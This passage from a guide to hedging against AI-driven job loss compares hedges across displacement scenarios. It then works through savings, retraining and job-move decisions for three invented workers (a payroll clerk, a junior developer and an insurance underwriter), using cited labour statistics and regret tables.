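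Few households own enough shares to replace a wage, so most would depend on what governments did with the gains from AI. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. Workers can vote or campaign for such policies, but they can't put them in place on their own.

### The hedges in each scenario

Table entries marked "evidence" are supported by studies of earlier workers, though selection bias weakens some of those studies. Entries marked "judgement" are inferences from the conditions and models above.

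| Hedge | Partial displacement | Broad displacement | Near-complete automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching occupation | Helps if other occupations are hiring and the pay cut is small (evidence) | Weak, because most occupations are cutting staff and newcomers crowd the rest (judgement) | Fails for most people, because few jobs are left (judgement) |
| Changing employer | Helps if the new employer faces a different threat (evidence) | Buys time if the new employer adopts AI more slowly (judgement) | Fails once machines do the same work for less (judgement) |
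| Moving town | Best with a job offer in a large labour market (evidence) | Weak, because AI spares few places (judgement) | Useful mainly for cheaper housing or family help (judgement) |
| Retraining | Some technical courses and employer-linked programmes raise pay (evidence) | Risky, because queues are longer and skills may lose value sooner (judgement) | Fails as a source of pay if AI learns the new skill too (judgement) |
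| Getting a licence | Helps where employers are short of licensed staff (evidence) | May outlast other credentials if the law limits entry and customers can pay (judgement) | Lasts only while the law reserves the work for people (judgement) |
| Learning to use AI at work | Worth a cheap course (judgement) | May delay a layoff, unless colleagues learn the same skills (judgement) | Fails once AI needs little supervision (judgement) |
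| Holding cash | Protects spending during a job search (evidence) | Still useful, but the search may outlast the money (judgement) | Covers the wait for public support or other income (judgement) |
| Relying on a partner's pay | Helps if the partner's job is secure (evidence) | Weaker, because both partners may lose work (judgement) | Fails unless the partner has a pension or investments (judgement) |
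| Owning a broad share fund | May grow, but could fall in the same recession that costs her the job (judgement) | Partly offsets lost pay if listed companies earn the profits (judgement) | The most useful private hedge if governments protect ownership, but too small for most people (judgement) |
| Negotiating severance pay | Pays for a longer search (evidence) | Still pays if the employer is solvent (judgement) | A single payment that can't replace a lasting wage (judgement) |

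## Three workers' plans with numbers

Few workers have the money and time for every hedge at once, so they have to decide what comes first. Suppose the payroll clerk and two other invented workers each have $10,000 to use and 200 free hours, about four hours a week for a year. The second worker is a 24-year-old junior software developer with $30,000 of student debt. The third is a 58-year-old insurance underwriter, who decides which applicants her company should insure and at what price. She owns a house and will have a pension.

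The clerk earns $50,000, below the 2025 median of $58,260 for payroll clerks in O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 43-3051.00*. The developer earns $85,000, far below the $135,980 median in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* but normal for a beginner. VnExpress' *US's computer engineering grads post second-highest unemployment rate* puts median early-career pay for computer science graduates at $87,000. The underwriter earns $80,000, close to the $77,860 median for May 2023 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Underwriters*.

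Data on typical savings are easier to find by age than by occupation. According to Experian's *Average Savings by Age in America*, median bank account balances ranged from $5,400 to $8,700 for age groups under 65 in 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that real median family income rose 7% between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, so these balances may also have grown.

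Every state caps its unemployment benefit, at less than $300 a week in some and more than $1,000 in others. The two better-paid workers would therefore replace a smaller share of their pay than the clerk. The table sets out their starting points, with assumed figures for savings and benefits:

| | Payroll clerk | Junior developer | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 45 | 24 | 58 |
| Pay | $50,000 | $85,000 | $80,000 |
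| Cash savings | $6,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Monthly spending | $3,400 | $3,500 | $4,000 |
| Monthly benefit, for six months | $1,900 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Likely loss if displaced, ignoring interest | $80,000 | $60,900 | $272,000 |

### The payroll clerk

The clerk should stay in payroll for now but start looking at other employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* projects that payroll jobs will fall 15.9% between 2025 and 2035, which is slow enough to give her some time. TechInformed reports that the same projections show office and administrative work as a whole losing 752,100 jobs. She could accept a pay cut of about $1,000, but not much more, for a clearly safer job.

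Her next $10,000 should go into cash, which would bring her cash to $16,000, just enough for an eight-month search. People without cash sometimes have to use their retirement savings. The Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments* reports that 9% of non-retired people who had been laid off in the past year had cashed out retirement savings, compared with 4% of others. At 45, the clerk would usually pay a 10% tax penalty on such a withdrawal, on top of income tax.

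She could spend 80 of her 200 hours learning to find and correct errors in automated payroll runs, and 60 on skills that other departments also need, such as analysing spreadsheets and explaining employment rules. She could spend the other 60 applying for jobs and contacting former colleagues. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which a 10-percentage-point increase in how well workers' skills transferred was associated with earnings losses that were 1% to 4% smaller. A benefit of that size justifies studying on some evenings, but not going a year without pay.

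The second-best option is a technical course at a community college, which would become the better choice if she lost her job and local employers were hiring its graduates. She should also check what kind of job it leads to. Manning and Aguirre describe research in which displaced workers who moved into more skilled jobs caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved into less skilled jobs never did, though some of that difference is probably due to selection.

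### The junior developer

The developer has little seniority to lose. If displacement cost him five months' pay and then 10% of his salary for three years, he would lose $35,400 plus $25,500, or $60,900. If he could find work only in computer support, where median pay is $62,890, he would lose about $22,100 a year instead of $8,500.

Software is highly exposed to AI, but the number of developers is officially projected to grow 10% by 2035. His immediate problem is that employers can be choosy about beginners. *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* (Ngo, 2026) reports that 7% of recent computer science graduates were unemployed in 2024, compared with 5.6% of all recent graduates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reports that 4.1 million of the 7.4 million Americans displaced in 2023–25 had been with their employer for less than three years.

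He should stay in software and favour an employer that trains its juniors, ideally in person. The Daily Upside reports that New York Fed researchers attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes new staff harder to train. That finding is about hiring, so it doesn't prove an office job would protect him from a layoff. But he needs to learn judgement from experienced colleagues if AI agents are going to write most of the code.

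Another $10,000 in cash would bring him to $15,000, slightly more than the $14,800 he needs for an eight-month job search. His second-best option is to pay down his student debt. If the loan charges 6.5% and his savings account pays 4%, keeping the $10,000 in cash instead costs him only $250 a year. A private loan at 12% would raise that cost to $800 and make repayment more attractive.

He might need less in savings if he lived with a parent, as 49% of Americans under 30 did in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. If moving home cut his spending by $1,200 a month, he would need only $5,200 for the same search. He already has nearly that much, so he could put the $10,000 towards the loan.

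He could use 100 hours to practise testing and securing code that AI has written, 60 to learn how one industry works, such as hospitals or freight, and 40 to keep up with classmates and former colleagues. A two-year master's degree is a much larger bet. It would cost him $40,000 in fees and $170,000 in lost pay, so he would have to earn $24,600 more a year afterwards to break even within ten years, at a 3% discount rate. The degree would make more sense if his employer paid the fees and let him study part-time.

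### The insurance underwriter

The underwriter has the most wealth but also the most to lose, because she may not find another job. Manning and Aguirre cite a finding that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35 to 44. In the latest displacement survey, 19.6% of displaced men aged 55 to 64 had left the labour force.

She plans to work for seven more years. If she spent a year out of work and then earned $60,000, she would lose $200,000 by 65. If she never worked again, she would lose $560,000. With a 20% chance of the worse outcome, her average loss is:

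(0.8 × $200,000) + (0.2 × $560,000) = $272,000

Software can already price a standard car policy, but pricing a policy for an unusual factory or a ship still takes more judgement. She should therefore stay with her employer but try to move from routine policies to complex ones. Other insurance jobs may offer little protection, since Manning and Aguirre give exposure scores of 53% for sales agents and 54% for claims clerks.

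Her second-best option is a safer job that pays $5,000 a year less. Suppose she has worked for her insurer for twenty years and would receive two weeks' severance per year of service, about $61,500 in total. After accounting for severance and seven years of lower pay in the safer job, displacement would leave her $175,500 worse off than moving now. She should move if staying raises her annual risk of displacement by more than about 2.8 percentage points. Without severance, the threshold would be 2.1 points.

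Her house and pension may make her feel better protected than she is. Beren (2026), in *Median Net Worth by Age, According to the Fed*, gives a median net worth of $411,900 for people aged 55 to 64, but she can't pay for groceries with a house. Suppose that her pension pays $24,000 a year from 65, or $16,800 from 60. If she lost her job at 58 and never found another, she would need this much cash to reach 60, before tax:

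(24 × $4,000) − $61,500 − (6 × $2,200) = $21,300

Another $10,000 would give her $19,000, close to the target. But if her $4,000 budget left out health insurance and a policy cost $900 a month, the target would double to $42,900. (A Danish underwriter wouldn't have this problem, because her health cover doesn't depend on an employer.) From 60, the reduced pension would pay only $1,400 a month, so she would also have to draw on retirement savings or move to a cheaper house.

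Her employer's retirement plan would be a better place for the $10,000 if the company offered a match she hadn't yet received in full. A 50% match would immediately turn the $10,000 into $15,000. Someone who leaves an employer at 55 or later can generally withdraw from that employer's plan without the early-withdrawal penalty.

She could spend 120 hours learning a complex line of insurance and 50 with the brokers who bring in that business. The remaining 30 would be enough to get written pension estimates for several retirement ages and compare a few household budgets. She could also apply for a credit line secured on her house while she still has a salary to show the bank, although lenders can freeze these lines in a downturn.

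### How the clerk's best choice depends on the odds

The clerk's three main options for $10,000 are holding cash, taking an evening course and buying AI shares. The payoffs are illustrative. Cash saves her from borrowing on a credit card at 20%, for one year under partial displacement and for three years in the two worse scenarios. The course raises her pay after displacement by $3,000 a year, for ten years under partial displacement and two under broad displacement. AI shares lose 70% if AI disappoints and gain 150% under near-complete automation. Under broad displacement, they are equally likely to do either.

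Regret is the gap between what a choice earns and what the best choice would have earned in the same scenario. The last column gives the largest regret she could have:

| $10,000 in | AI disappoints and she keeps her job | Partial displacement | Broad displacement | Near-complete automation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $0 | +$2,000 | +$6,000 | +$6,000 | $13,600 |
| Evening course | −$10,000 | +$15,600 | −$4,300 | −$10,000 | $25,000 |
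| AI shares | −$7,000 | $0 | +$4,000 | +$15,000 | $15,600 |

Cash is never a disaster, so it suits someone who has no idea which scenario is coming. If she has a view, she can multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results:

| Chance of each scenario, in the same order | Cash | Course | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 8%, 2% | **+$1,200** | −$1,860 | −$3,580 |
| 20%, 30%, 40%, 10% | **+$3,600** | −$40 | +$1,700 |
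| 5%, 80%, 10%, 5% | +$2,500 | **+$11,050** | +$800 |
| 5%, 15%, 30%, 50% | +$5,100 | −$4,450 | **+$8,350** |

The third row could describe a clerk whose employer has just announced layoffs while nearby hospitals are still hiring. If we exclude the two worst scenarios, the course beats cash once her chance of displacement passes about 42%. An annual risk of 2% adds up to 18% over ten years, and an annual risk of 5% adds up to 40%, both below that threshold.

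A higher base rate of layoffs would favour the course. Mahoning Matters reports that 7% of adults in a Federal Reserve survey had been laid off in the previous twelve months, and a 7% annual risk compounds to a 52% chance of at least one layoff over ten years. But the survey includes people in short-lived jobs, who lose them more often than someone with twelve years' service. The clerk can also put off the course until the danger is closer.

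Even if she believes the odds in the last row, she should build up her emergency cash before buying AI shares. Her $10,000 would cover about seven months of spending after a 150% gain, but less than one month after a crash.

### Steps ranked by regret

The clerk can start with steps that would cost her little if AI never threatened her job:

| Step | Cost if AI displacement never comes |
|---|---|
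| Cutting fixed costs by $300 a month | Some comfort, but she saves $3,600 a year |
| Keeping up with former colleagues | A few evenings |
| Learning broad skills and how to use AI at work | About $300 and 140 hours |
| Holding another $10,000 in cash | About $400 a year, if shares would have earned 4 points more |
| Putting $10,000 into AI shares | $7,000 in a crash |
| Leaving payroll early for $6,000 a year less | About $51,000 over ten years |
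| Taking a three-year degree | $180,000, minus any rise in pay |

The first four also help after an ordinary layoff, an illness or a divorce. The last three are bets on a particular future.

The ranking differs for the other two workers. The developer would lose little by changing employer, while the underwriter would lose severance rights built up over twenty years. Cutting fixed costs ranks near the top for all three.

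### Dates for reviewing the plan

A worker who sets dates in advance is less likely to change plans after every alarming headline, or to ignore a slow decline. The thresholds below are judgements:

| Date | Worker | What to check | When to change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027, then every January | Underwriter | Pension estimate and severance terms | If severance gets worse, accept a safer job at a lower level of risk |
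| February, May, August and November 2027 | Developer | Unemployment among recent graduates | If it passes 7%, save enough for twelve months |
| 1 March 2027, then every three months | Clerk | Local vacancies in payroll and other work | If only payroll vacancies halve, apply outside payroll |
| When the new official job projections come out in 2027 | All three | Projected change in their occupation | If the outlook is much worse, redo the stay-or-leave calculation |

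The New York Fed updates its graduate figures in those four months. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish its 2026–36 projections in 2027. The bureau's displacement survey is too slow to serve as a warning, since the next one isn't due until January 2028.

Some events should prompt a new calculation before the next planned date. The clerk should redo hers within two weeks if a colleague leaves and software takes over the work. The underwriter should do the same if her company stops sending routine applications to people.

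### Common errors and their signs

A worker may train for a job that few local employers are hiring for. A warning sign is that she can name the college and the certificate but not three local employers that have advertised the job in the past month. Even a degree doesn't guarantee suitable work. In early 2026, 41.5% of recent American graduates were in jobs that don't usually require a degree, according to the New York Fed.

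Workers often build up shares in their employer without planning to, because a discount scheme or annual bonus adds a few more each year. A worker can tell this has happened if her employer is the largest holding on her investment statement. She should also count the shares in her retirement account and work out what she would have left if the company failed.

Others wait for certainty, and their plans always begin "if they announce layoffs". But only about 45% of the long-serving Americans displaced in 2023–25 received written notice, and the share was 42% among those whose employer had abolished their position.
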